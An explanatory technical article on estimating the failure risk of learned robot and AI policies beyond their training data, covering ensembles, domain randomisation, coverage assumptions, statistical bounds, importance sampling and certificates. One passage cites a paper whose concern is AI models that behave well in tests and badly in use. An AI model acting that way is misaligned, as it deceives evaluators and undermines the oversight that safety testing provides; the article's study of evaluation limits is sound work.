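# Estimating the Risk of Learned AI Systems Outside Their Training Data with Ensembles and Sampled Conditions

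## What is being estimated, and on what assumption

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, or from practice in a simulator, rather than from hand-written rules. Before releasing one, developers want to know how often it will fail. Tests on fresh data of the same kind as the training data only partly answer this, because people also use the system in places and on inputs that the training data did not contain. Developers can try to estimate the risk there with two families of methods. In the first, they train several models on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In the second, they vary the conditions over a chosen range and count the failures.

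Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a walking policy for a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot entirely in simulation, with 8,192 simulated copies practising in parallel for about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A policy is the learned rule by which an agent or robot chooses its actions. This one takes in joint angles, body tilt and a joystick command, and outputs target positions for 12 joints. It has no camera input, so it cannot detect a slippery floor in advance. Friction between foot and floor is an environment parameter, a number that describes the conditions rather than a weight inside the network. Naik and colleagues trained one policy with friction fixed at 1.0 and another with friction drawn at random between 0.6 and 1.0, then tested both on a wet vinyl sheet. The robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with the first policy and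 in none with the second.

Someone buying this robot would want to know how often it will fall on their own floors. Ten trials without a fall are weak evidence that it rarely falls, because a robot that falls 26% of the time would still complete ten trials without falling about one time in twenty. The difference between the policies could also be chance, since two policies equally likely to fall would split three falls this unevenly about one time in five. Naik and colleagues give no friction coefficient for the wet vinyl, so it is unclear whether that floor was within the range from 0.6 to 1.0.

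### Risk, on average and in the tail

The training distribution is the mix of conditions that produced the training data. For the robot, it consists of the simulated floors, body masses and commands, and how often each occurred. Deployment conditions are the system's inputs and surroundings in real use, and how often each occurs. Either can differ from the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the developer declares that the system is meant to work.

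Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has not agreed on a more precise definition, and they classify the ways a distribution can change. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a delivery drone with a vision model trained on daytime images flies at night. The relation between input and correct answer can also change. For example, as the drone's motors wear, its learned model of its own motion becomes inaccurate. They add that in-distribution inputs are not necessarily safe, because a model can also do badly on rare inputs from the training distribution.

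Risk is the expected loss, or the probability of failure, over a stated distribution of conditions. Write $r(\xi)$ for the probability that the robot falls on a floor with friction $\xi$, and $q(\xi)$ for how common such floors are in deployment. The risk is then

$$R = \int r(\xi)\, q(\xi)\, d\xi .$$

The risk depends on both the policy and the floors the robot walks on. Suppose the robot falls on 1% of walks over dry floors and 30% of walks over wet ones. The same policy then has a risk of about 1.6% in an office where 2% of walks cross a wet floor, and 6.8% in a restaurant kitchen where 20% do.

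An average can also hide the cases that people care about most. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Judging by the worst case alone is no better, because a car that must never crash could never be driven. Measures of tail risk fall between the average and the worst case. The value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases.

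A made-up repair bill shows the difference. Of 100 equally likely runs, 90 cost nothing, 9 cost $10 and 1 costs $1,000. The mean is $10.90. At the 5% level, the value at risk is $10 and the conditional value at risk is (1,000 + 4 × 10) / 5 = $208. If the $1,000 repair costs $10,000 instead, the value at risk stays at $10 but the conditional value at risk rises to $2,008.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as a fall, it makes more sense to look for the tail among conditions than among single runs. This means working out the failure rate on each kind of floor, then averaging over the worst kinds. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) used this idea in training in *EPOpt*. They simulated a hopping robot with many body masses, ground frictions and joint properties, and updated the policy only on the worst-scoring fraction of the runs.

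### Two families of methods, three uses

An ensemble is several models trained separately on the same task. The members should give similar outputs where the training data determine the answer. Elsewhere their outputs can differ, and this disagreement suggests that the data contained little information about the input. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) obtained useful disagreement from networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The approach doesn't require anyone to list in advance what might change. Its weakness is that the members can share errors. For example, five networks trained only on dry floors may all choose the same wrong step on a wet floor.

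The sampling family works on the conditions. A tester varies the environment parameters, obtains a simulator family (the set of simulated environments that result), runs the policy in many of them and counts failures. For a chatbot the varied conditions are prompts, and for a self-driving car they are traffic scenes. The result is a failure rate, which disagreement alone does not give. It holds for the sampled range: the set of conditions from which the tests come, with the probabilities used. Whether it holds anywhere else depends partly on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between performance in simulation and in the real world. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. Its error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images and about 1.5 cm on real ones. (Terms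 vary here. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this the performance gap, and keep "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments themselves.)

The word "ensemble" is ambiguous because some authors use it for sets of simulated conditions as well as sets of networks. The "model ensembles" in the subtitle of *EPOpt* are sets of simulated worlds in which one policy is run, whereas a deep ensemble runs many networks on the same input. A spread of scores across simulated worlds shows how much the conditions affect that policy's performance, but it does not show that the policy's training data were sparse.

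People also run together three uses of these methods:

- **Training over a range** changes the policy. The usual form is domain randomisation, in which each training episode gets randomly drawn parameters, as with the robot's friction between 0.6 and 1.0. It may well make the robot steadier, but it yields no estimate of how steady.
- **Testing over a range** leaves the policy alone and yields an estimate. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, kept the two ranges separate for another four-legged robot. They trained with friction from 0.05 to 4.5 and loads up to 6 kg, and ran their simulated tests with friction from 0.04 to 6.0 and loads up to 7 kg.
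- **Raising an alarm during use** concerns one input at a time. A monitor checks what the robot is meeting now, so that it can stop or slow down before it falls. Disagreement suits this job because computing it does not require the right answer.

An alarm can rank inputs well from safest to most dangerous without measuring how often the dangerous ones occur. A failure rate measures that frequency but does not warn when a particular input is dangerous. Sinha and colleagues make a similar distinction between statistics about a population of inputs and confidence in a single prediction.

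### The coverage assumption

A failure rate measured over a sampled range is a valid estimate of deployment risk only if the range contains the deployment conditions and the sampling gives them enough probability. This is the coverage assumption. Roboticists mostly state it as an aim. Kumar and colleagues write that the situations seen in training should encompass what the robot will encounter. Tobin and colleagues hypothesize that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like one more variation. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, call it a hope and observe that people adjust the ranges by trial and error after a failed transfer.

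Designers choose the range, and their choices for friction probably differ more than real floors do between laboratories. Naik and colleagues used 0.6 to 1.0, and Kumar and colleagues used 0.05 to 4.5. *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025) uses 0.6 to 2.0 for the same robot model as Naik and colleagues.

The assumption can fail in three ways.

A parameter's true value may lie outside the range assumed for it. This problem arose earlier in robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for imperfectly known machines, where engineers assume bounds on the unknown parameters and guarantee stability everywhere inside them. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) proves for a broad class of linear systems that any controller with such a guarantee becomes unstable at some parameter value outside the bounds. How much this matters depends on how often such values occur.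 In one of the paper's examples, the bounds contained 91% of the cases that would arise in practice. A controller guaranteed stable within those bounds was unstable in 2.3% of all cases. A second controller, with no guarantee, was unstable in about 0.02% of the region within the bounds, but it failed 112 times less often over all cases because it was stable far more often outside them.

**A value lies inside the range but gets too little probability.** If a tester draws wet floors 2% of the time and sells the robot to the restaurant kitchen, the test result is 1.6% when the true figure is 6.8%. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, similarly warn that a training range containing the true value is of little use if almost no draws fall near it. Sometimes even a fair share of draws is too small. Mehta and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander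 with engine strengths drawn evenly from 8 to 20. Weak engines make landing harder, and the policy still failed with them even though a quarter of the draws fell between 8 and 11. A policy trained only on that quarter did much better.

**Training never varied the factor that matters.** Naik and colleagues also sent their robot across the side of a slope. A policy trained on flat ground without randomisation fell in 9 of 10 trials, and the policy trained with varied friction fell in some. After they added slopes of up to 20 degrees to the training, the robot either got across or stopped partway and stood still. This was easy to fix because the simulator could already tilt the ground, but it is harder when the simulator lacks the mechanism. *Physical AI* describes a robot that opens kitchen drawers easily in simulation but stalls on real ones, which have a soft-close damper that nobody modelled.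 No setting of the simulator's existing parameters would reproduce the stall. A simulator can also include a feature that the real world lacks. In the work behind *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), the simulated stairs at first had slightly slanted risers because of how the software stored terrain. The policy learned to exploit the slant and transferred poorly to real stairs.

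A robot can do well in conditions its training did not cover. Kumar and colleagues' robot was trained without sinking ground, vegetation or stairs, yet it crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing and succeeded in 70% of its trials down a flight of trail stairs. But there was no reason to trust a simulated failure rate for these conditions beforehand, and the success rates became known only when the robot walked there.

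### Noise and lack of data

*JUCAL* (2026) gives the usual definitions of two kinds of uncertainty in a model's predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, which would remain even for someone who knew the true distribution perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about that distribution. For example, a pebble that happens to roll under the robot's foot is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, while a type of floor it has never walked on is a source of epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement in an ensemble is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

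The line between chance and ignorance depends on how one sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone measures the coin's full physical state, and is then partly a matter of knowledge. The same is true of floor friction. In one customer's kitchen it is a fixed number that nobody has measured, but it varies across the thousand floors where a company's robots work. A tester who draws friction at random treats ignorance as chance. This is reasonable for the company if the draws match its floors, but misleading for a customer whose floor is always wet.

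Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although many textbooks describe it as the part that shrinks with more data. In his construction, a hidden fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and observations can come from two places. Every observation from the first place is a fair coin flip unconnected to the hidden fact, while every observation from the second equals the hidden fact. All the training data come from the first place, but the question concerns the second. A million training examples therefore leave the uncertainty at its original one bit, whereas a single observation from the second place removes it.

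In a noisy version, a small share $\eta$ of the training data does come from the second place, and the uncertainty hardly changes until the number of examples approaches $1/\eta$. If one training walk in 10,000 crosses a wet floor, a developer needs thousands of walks before the uncertainty about wet floors falls much, and if none does, more walks on dry floors cannot reduce it.

### Origins, and the distance of the evidence from real use

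Control engineers were estimating failure probabilities by random sampling in the early 1990s; the bibliography of *Sample Reuse Techniques of Randomized Algorithms for Control under Uncertainty* (2008) lists papers by Stengel and Ray from 1991 and 1993. Rajeswaran and colleagues applied the idea of a distribution of simulators to neural network policies in 2016, and Tobin and colleagues applied domain randomisation to camera images the next year. Ensembles have a separate history. Researchers had long combined networks to improve accuracy before Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed, also in 2016, using ensembles to measure uncertainty.

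The evidence that these estimates predict real failures varies in how directly it bears on real use. Proofs are the least direct, because they establish what follows if the conditions obey a stated distribution, but not whether they do. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the change themselves, so they know exactly what differed, but only for that one change. Benchmarks let many methods be compared on the same shifted data, though Sinha and colleagues note that it is often unclear what the scores mean for a robot in service. Paired trials run one policy in simulation and on hardware, which directly measures the sim-to-real gap under laboratory conditions. Developers can get closer to real use by recording forecasts before a release and comparing them afterwards with what users encountered. Records of deployed systems come from real use, but nobody controlled the conditions, and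 accident records give no failure rate unless someone also counted the hours without accidents.

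## Proofs about sampled test conditions

The simplest proofs concern a fixed system. A tester draws $n$ conditions independently from a test distribution $q$ and runs the system once in each. The share of runs that fail estimates $R_q$, the risk under $q$. The tester wants to know $R_p$, the risk under the deployment distribution $p$. The earlier formula for risk used $q$ for the deployment distribution, but from here on we write it as $p$.

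### Clean records and average scores

If the system fails with probability $R_q$ on each run, all $n$ runs succeed with probability $(1-R_q)^n$. Let $\delta$ be the chance of error that the tester accepts, say 5%. If $R_q$ were larger than $1-\delta^{1/n}$, a clean record would have had a probability below $\delta$. So after $n$ runs without a failure, the tester can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

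$$R_q \le 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

At 95% confidence, the bound for 1,000 clean runs is $1-0.05^{0.001}$, or about 0.3%. For ten clean runs it is 26%, as for the robot on wet vinyl. The bound for $n$ clean runs is close to $3/n$, so it takes about three million clean runs to show that a system fails less than once in a million runs.

The 95% describes the procedure, so a tester who follows it once will state a false bound with probability at most 5%, whatever the true failure rate. This guarantee does not extend to repeated tests. If twenty vendors each submit a system that fails 0.3% of the time, just above the bound, each has a 5% chance of a clean record, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will get it. The same problem arises when a developer retrains and retests until a clean record appears, even with fresh conditions every time. Reusing the old conditions is worse, because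 the retraining may have fixed exactly those cases.

When some runs fail, testers can use the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. This bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is $\delta$. With no failures, it reduces to the formula above.

Some outcomes are scores rather than successes and failures, such as the share of a task that a robot completes. For independent scores between 0 and 1 with true mean $\mu$ and sample average $\bar Z$, Hoeffding's inequality states that

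$$\Pr\left(|\bar Z-\mu|>t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For an error in one direction only, the factor of 2 disappears, and the margin at confidence $1-\delta$ is $t=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. At 95% confidence, the margin for 1,000 runs is 0.039, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 3.9% if all the runs are clean, thirteen times looser than the 0.3% above. The bound is loose because the inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it must hold for even the most variable scores in that range. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. For scores between $a$ and $b$, the margin is multiplied by $b-a$.

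### When deployment follows another distribution

A bound on $R_q$ can still yield a bound on $R_p$, though a looser one. Let $r(\xi)$ again be the probability of failure in condition $\xi$, and choose a number $k\ge 1$. A condition is well covered if $p(\xi)\le k\,q(\xi)$, meaning that deployment produces it at most $k$ times as often as the tests do, and poorly covered otherwise.

1. The deployment risk is the sum of two parts, the integral of $r(\xi)\,p(\xi)$ over the well-covered conditions and the same integral over the poorly covered ones.
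2. In the first part, $p(\xi)$ is at most $k\,q(\xi)$. Replacing it gives at most $k$ times the integral of $r(\xi)\,q(\xi)$, which is at most $k R_q$.
3. In the second part, $r(\xi)$ is at most 1. Replacing it leaves the total probability that deployment gives to poorly covered conditions.

Together,

$$R_p \;\le\; k\,R_q \;+\; \Pr_{\xi\sim p}\big[\,p(\xi)>k\,q(\xi)\,\big].$$

Suppose a system has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, and 2% of its deployment falls in conditions that are more than five times as common there as in the tests. With $k=5$, the bound is 5 × 0.3% + 2% = 3.5%. A million tests without a failure would shrink the first term to 0.0015%, but the bound would still be just above 2%, because more tests from $q$ don't lower the second term.

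The bound holds for every $k$, so the tester can choose the $k$ that gives the smallest bound. In the restaurant kitchen, wet floors were ten times as common as in the tests (20% against 2%), and the test risk was 1.6%. With $k=5$, wet floors are poorly covered and the bound is 5 × 1.6% + 20% = 28%. With $k=10$, they are well covered and the bound is 10 × 1.6% = 16%. The true risk was 6.8%, so both bounds are correct but loose.

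Using the bound requires some knowledge of $p$, which tests drawn from $q$ cannot provide, but it does not require observing failures in deployment. For example, a robot company could estimate the second term by measuring friction on its customers' floors.

Could a cleverer analysis of the same tests get rid of the second term? Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that it could not. Take two systems that behave identically except in one kind of condition, where their failure rates differ by $L$. That condition makes up a share $a$ of the tests and a share $b$ of deployment. Unless it turns up among the $n$ tests, nothing distinguishes the two systems, and the chance that it never turns up is $(1-a)^n$. For at least one of the systems, any estimate of the deployment risk then has an expected error of at least

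$$\frac{bL}{4}(1-a)^n .$$

Srivastava's main concern is AI models that behave well in tests and badly in use, but the proof also applies to one of the paper's everyday examples, a self-driving car whose tests contain little snow. Suppose snow appears in one test drive in 10,000 but on half of one owner's trips, and the car has two possible versions, one that always fails in snow and one that never does. After 1,000 test drives, the expected error in the risk estimate is at least 11 percentage points. After 50,000, this lower bound is below 0.1 points, because at least one drive has almost certainly included snow. If the tests never include snow, the bound stays at 12.5 points however many drives are run.

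Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, has a theorem of the same shape for a different problem. An agent learns a model of its environment from data that one policy collected, then acts under another policy. The theorem limits how far the model's forecast of the total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be from the true value (here an average over a fixed set of possible environments). The error is at most

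$$\Pr(\text{coverage failure}) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}\,,$$

where $\eta$ is the model's excess prediction error on its training distribution, in bits. A coverage failure means that the agent enters a situation more than $c$ times as common under the new policy as in training. With $c=5$, an error of 0.001 bits and a 2% chance of a coverage failure, the bound is 4.2% + 2% = 6.2%. Better training can remove the 4.2% and leaves the 2%.

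Both terms are necessary. Suwandi shows this for the first with a small counterexample in which the training data contain only a safe action and the new policy tries another action 2% of the time. The model predicts a reward of 0 for the untried action, whose true reward is 1, so its training error is zero but its forecast is wrong by exactly 2%. The theorem counts a coverage failure once per episode, however many steps the agent then spends in unfamiliar conditions, so a long episode does not by itself raise the bound. A supporting result in the paper uses the same step as the derivation for sampled tests above, but counts only the excess of $p$ over $kq$, not all of $p$. This lowers the kitchen's bound at $k=5$ from 28% to 18%.

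Coverage also depends on what the system chooses to do. In another of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of two-way choices, and the training data come from coin flips. With 20 choices, any particular sequence appears about once in a million episodes. The model correctly gives a 50% chance of reward to every sequence except one, to which it gives 75% when the true chance is 25%. A planner that looks for the best sequence always picks that one, although the model's training error is less than a millionth of a bit.

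### Rare failures and importance sampling

A tester who knows how often deployment produces each condition can do better than a bound. For the kitchen, weighting the failure rates on wet and dry floors by the kitchen's own share of each gives the true 6.8%. Importance sampling applies this correction to every single run, and its main use is for failures too rare to find by plain sampling. The tester deliberately draws from a distribution $q$, called the proposal, that makes failures common, and then reweights:

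$$\hat R_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\frac{p(\xi_i)}{q(\xi_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Under $q$, the average of each term is the integral of $r(\xi)\,\frac{p(\xi)}{q(\xi)}\,q(\xi)$. The two $q$'s cancel and leave the deployment risk, provided that $q$ gives some probability to every condition in which a failure can occur.

Suppose a delivery robot meets ice on one walk in 100,000 and falls on 40% of those walks. Its risk of falling on ice is then 4 in a million per walk, so plain sampling would need 250,000 walks on average to see one fall. A tester instead puts ice in half of 1,000 test walks and sees 200 falls. Each fall has weight 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 200 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which equals the true risk of 4 in a million.

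Suppose the robot also trips over loose cables, which the tester did not think of. In deployment, a cable lies in its path on one walk in 10,000, and the robot falls on half of those walks, so its total risk is 54 in a million. The proposal produces a cable only once in a million walks, so nearly every batch of 1,000 tests contains no cable and gives an estimate of about 4 in a million, which is more than thirteen times too low. About one batch in 2,000 includes a fall over a cable. That fall has a weight of 100, which raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimates average to the true risk over all possible batches, but a single batch gives one that is far too low or far too high.

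Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They estimate how often a language model produces a given rare output in response to a fixed prompt, using the same model with altered parameters as the proposal. Here $p$ is known exactly, because the original model assigns a probability to every output, whereas for floors or traffic someone has to estimate it. But an output's weight is a product over all its tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time). If the two models differ by 10% in the same direction on each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000.

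Training the proposal to produce the event more often can also make it concentrate on the few easiest ways of producing it. Yang and colleagues monitor the spread of the weights and hold the proposal closer to the original model when the spread grows. This catches instability that appears in the samples. It would not have caught the missing cables, since the 200 falls on ice all had the same weight. On events with known probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, in the experiments where they could check the answer best, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the same computing effort. It was still imprecise in absolute terms: for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates from 128 samples on a small model were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. (Another way to handle rare failures, extrapolating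 from the highest scores in an ordinary sample, avoids the need for a proposal.)

### Many parameters at once

Testers who want to know where a system fails, as well as how often, may have too many combinations of conditions to test. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested a scripted pick-and-place controller for a simulated robot arm over eight parameters: friction, object mass, how far the object's weight is off-centre, object size, error in the joint positions, number of obstacles, object shape and placement. Ten values for each of the five continuous parameters make 100,000 combinations. With six obstacle counts, four shapes and eight placements, the total is 19.2 million. Kim's computer took about 4.5 hours for 10,000 runs, so running every combination once would take about a year. Each additional parameter with ten values would multiply that time by ten.

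Random sampling avoids this explosion for the average failure rate. The zero-failure bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 1,000 draws without a failure give the same bound of 0.3% with eight parameters or eight hundred. But more parameters make a mismatch between $p$ and $q$ much worse. Suppose a customer's conditions are spread evenly over only half of the tested range in each of eight parameters. Each condition in that region is then $2^8=256$ times as common in deployment as in the tests. With $k=256$, the bound rises from 0.3% to 77%.

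Kim divided the available runs into two stages. The first stage used Latin hypercube sampling to spread 10,000 runs evenly over the whole space for one arm, a Franka Panda. This method divides each continuous parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and takes one value from each slice. It covers each parameter's range evenly but covers combinations of parameters only sparsely, since 10,000 points would fill a grid with only about three values in each of eight dimensions.

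The second stage concentrated on the boundary between success and failure. Kim divided each continuous parameter into ten bins, computed the success rate in each, and narrowed the range to the bins with rates between 30% and 70%. Kim then did another 10,000 runs in the remaining space, 30% of them in a corner with slippery, heavy objects, where the success rate fell most steeply. A run near the boundary gives more information about where the boundary lies than a run where the arm nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

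Kim used all 20,000 runs to fit a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time. It gives 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg and 0.82 for one of 1 kg (Kim's text has 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not follow from the formula). A statistical model of the risk based on all the runs was also slightly better at telling failures from successes than one based on only the first stage. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed run as riskier 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the first-stage model. Some of that gain may come from having twice as much data.

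With this design, the raw success rate does not estimate deployment performance, because no factory draws its objects from Kim's two sampling schemes. The rate was 33.3% in the first stage, 63.9% in the second and 48.6% for the two together. Reweighting the runs, as in importance sampling, could produce an estimate for a given factory, but only if we knew how often each combination occurs there.

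A separate set of 68 scenarios shows how strongly success rates depend on the test distribution. A scripted controller for the same arm had a 33.3% success rate under even sampling but succeeded in all 68 scenarios. Kim also fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It succeeded in 97.65% of trials on LIBERO, an academic benchmark that runs in a different simulator, but in none of the 68 scenarios. Applying the zero-failure formula to successes instead of failures gives an upper bound of 4.3% on its success rate over scenarios like these, at 95% confidence. Kim attributes the drop to differences in rendering, physics and scenes. Six other tested models also failed every time, even with standard objects and lighting, so a mismatch in how the simulator and the models exchange images and commands may explain part of the drop.

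### Certificates for finished policies

Several groups now present these bounds as certificates, statements that a particular policy's failure rate is below some limit with a stated confidence. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for a buyer who can run a vendor's policy but cannot look inside it. An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete the task or exceeds its safety budget. Counting both matters because a policy can avoid unsafe acts by ending every episode early, or complete the task by ignoring safety. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed at the task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

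GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting and passed a policy only if the exact binomial upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. They wanted 90% confidence in all the noise settings of a test at once, so they divided the 10% chance of error among the settings, which allowed 1.1% for each when there were nine. Without noise, two of the twelve policies passed. Another policy failed in only 4.6% of episodes but did not pass because its upper bound was 5.1%.

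Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed minimum for average reward, but this minimum can be very loose. On a navigation task, one policy had an average reward of 26.45 and a guaranteed minimum average of −273.54, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful to a buyer. The margin is 300 points at this confidence because the reward could range over 20,000 points.

These certificates apply to the noise settings tested, as the simulator generates them. One policy that passed without noise still passed, failing in 3.0% of navigation episodes, when the tester added Gaussian noise at a level of 0.10 to its actions. With the same noise on its observations as well, it failed in 68%. With uniform noise at the same nominal level, it failed in 48%. A buyer who knew the size of the noise on a real sensor but not its shape could therefore misjudge the failure rate by 20 percentage points. GS and colleagues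 call the settings a policy passes its operational design domain, a much narrower use of the term than in industry. They write that the method still needs testing in a real deployment.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine certification with training for two systems, a cart that balances a pole and a drone with four rotors. After training, they test the policy on fresh random scenarios in simulation. If the policy fails a scenario by breaking a safety limit or scoring too low, they add that scenario to the training set, retrain and restart the check from scratch. A policy passes when it completes a check without failing, which establishes with 99% confidence that it fails at most 1% of scenarios. (By the zero-failure formula, 459 clean runs are enough.) The guarantee applies only to the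 final policy. Each check also has up to a 1% chance of passing a policy that fails more than 1% of scenarios, so the chance of ending with such a policy grows with the number of checks.

This guarantee covers starting states drawn uniformly from an ellipsoid, together with whatever disturbances the simulator applies. For the drone, the ellipsoid has twelve dimensions, covering position, orientation and their rates of change. Nearly all of its volume lies near the surface, and an inner ellipsoid half as wide along each axis contains only 1/4,096 of the total. A policy could therefore fail from every starting state in the inner ellipsoid and still meet the 1% limit, even though a real drone may well start there on every flight. Such a failure is unlikely because those states are probably the easiest, but that conclusion comes from knowledge of drones rather than from the certificate.

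Curcio and colleagues also tested cart and drone policies outside the certified distribution. They had enlarged the ellipsoid in stages and certified a policy at each stage, and they compared policies from the first and last stages. One first-stage cart policy could not stabilise the pole, and neither first-stage drone policy completed a course of waypoints in a more detailed simulator. The final policies, certified over larger regions, did better, and flew the real drone even in the wind from a large fan. They conclude that the size of the certified region indicates how well a policy will transfer. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from experiments on two machines, and the 1% limit does not extend to the hardware.

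Sampled conditions can also be used to certify how useful a network is. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to propose short plans of action for four simulated systems, including a vehicle and a robot arm. Before each step, a filter checks the proposed plan against a model of the system and falls back on a stored safe plan if the new one fails. This guarantees that the system stays within its limits however bad the network is, but only if a safe first plan exists and the real system behaves exactly like the model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the test conditions cover later ones, so sampling is needed only to estimate the network's usefulness, measured by the share of its proposals that the filter accepts. That share was between 97.2% and 99.1%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives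 a lower bound on its expected value over newly sampled episodes.

All these certificates require the policy to be fixed before the test. If the policy was chosen by training on the sampled simulators, the bound needs an extra term, because training has adapted the policy to those samples.

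## Proofs about training over many simulators

Domain randomisation trains one policy to do well on average across a simulator family. Let $V_\xi(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with environment parameters $\xi$, and let $\nu$ be the distribution from which each training episode draws its parameters. Perfect training would find the policy

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[V_\xi(\pi)\big].$$

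Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analyse how much this policy can lose in the real world. They model the real world as a simulator with unknown parameters $\xi^*$ and define the sim-to-real gap as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_{\xi^*}(\pi')-V_{\xi^*}(\pi).$$

Both terms are real-world scores, so this definition is narrower than the usual one, which compares simulation with reality. The gap measures how much worse a policy scores than the best possible one, not how often it fails. If the best policy falls on half its walks over ice, a policy that matches it has a gap of zero.

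### How the bound grows with the number of simulators

Suppose the family contains $M$ simulators and training draws each equally often. Suppose also that some policy, not necessarily the trained one, has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulator.

1. The trained policy has the highest average score of all policies, so its average gap over the $M$ simulators is also at most $C$.
2. Its $M$ gaps therefore add up to at most $MC$.
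3. No gap is negative, so its gap in any single simulator is at most $MC$. If the real world is one of the $M$, this limit applies there too.

With ten simulators and $C=2$ points, the trained policy could lose 20 points in the real world and nothing in the nine simulators with other parameters. This is the earlier argument about sampled tests with $k=M$, because the real parameters occur in every deployment episode but in only one of every $M$ training episodes.

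To find a value for $C$, Chen and colleagues construct a policy with memory. If any two simulators respond differently enough to at least one action, this policy can spend its first steps on the actions that tell them apart, then switch to the best behaviour for the simulator it has identified. The resulting bound grows roughly as $M^3$, with extra logarithmic factors that Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later reduced. If some simulators are nearly indistinguishable, the bound for an episode of $H$ steps is

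$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right),$$

where $D$ limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Ten times as many simulators make this bound a little over 32 times as large. The true dependence on $M$ may be milder. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy has some family and some real world for which its gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, which grows only about threefold when $M$ grows tenfold.

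The bound grows more slowly than $H$, so the loss per step shrinks in long episodes, but the episodes may have to be very long before the bound is informative. Each step gives at most one point of reward, so the gap can never exceed $H$. If the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, then with $D=10$ and $M=10$ the bound would drop below $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 steps a second.

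These results require training to find the policy that is best on average, and that policy needs memory to adapt to the simulator it is in. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes permanent damage. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, point out that all the bounds they know of require a finite set of actions or something stricter, whereas a motor accepts any voltage in a range.

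The most important premise for risk estimation is that the real world belongs to the family of simulators. The bound does not apply to the kitchen drawer with the soft-close damper, because none of the simulators in the family, however many there are, models the damper.

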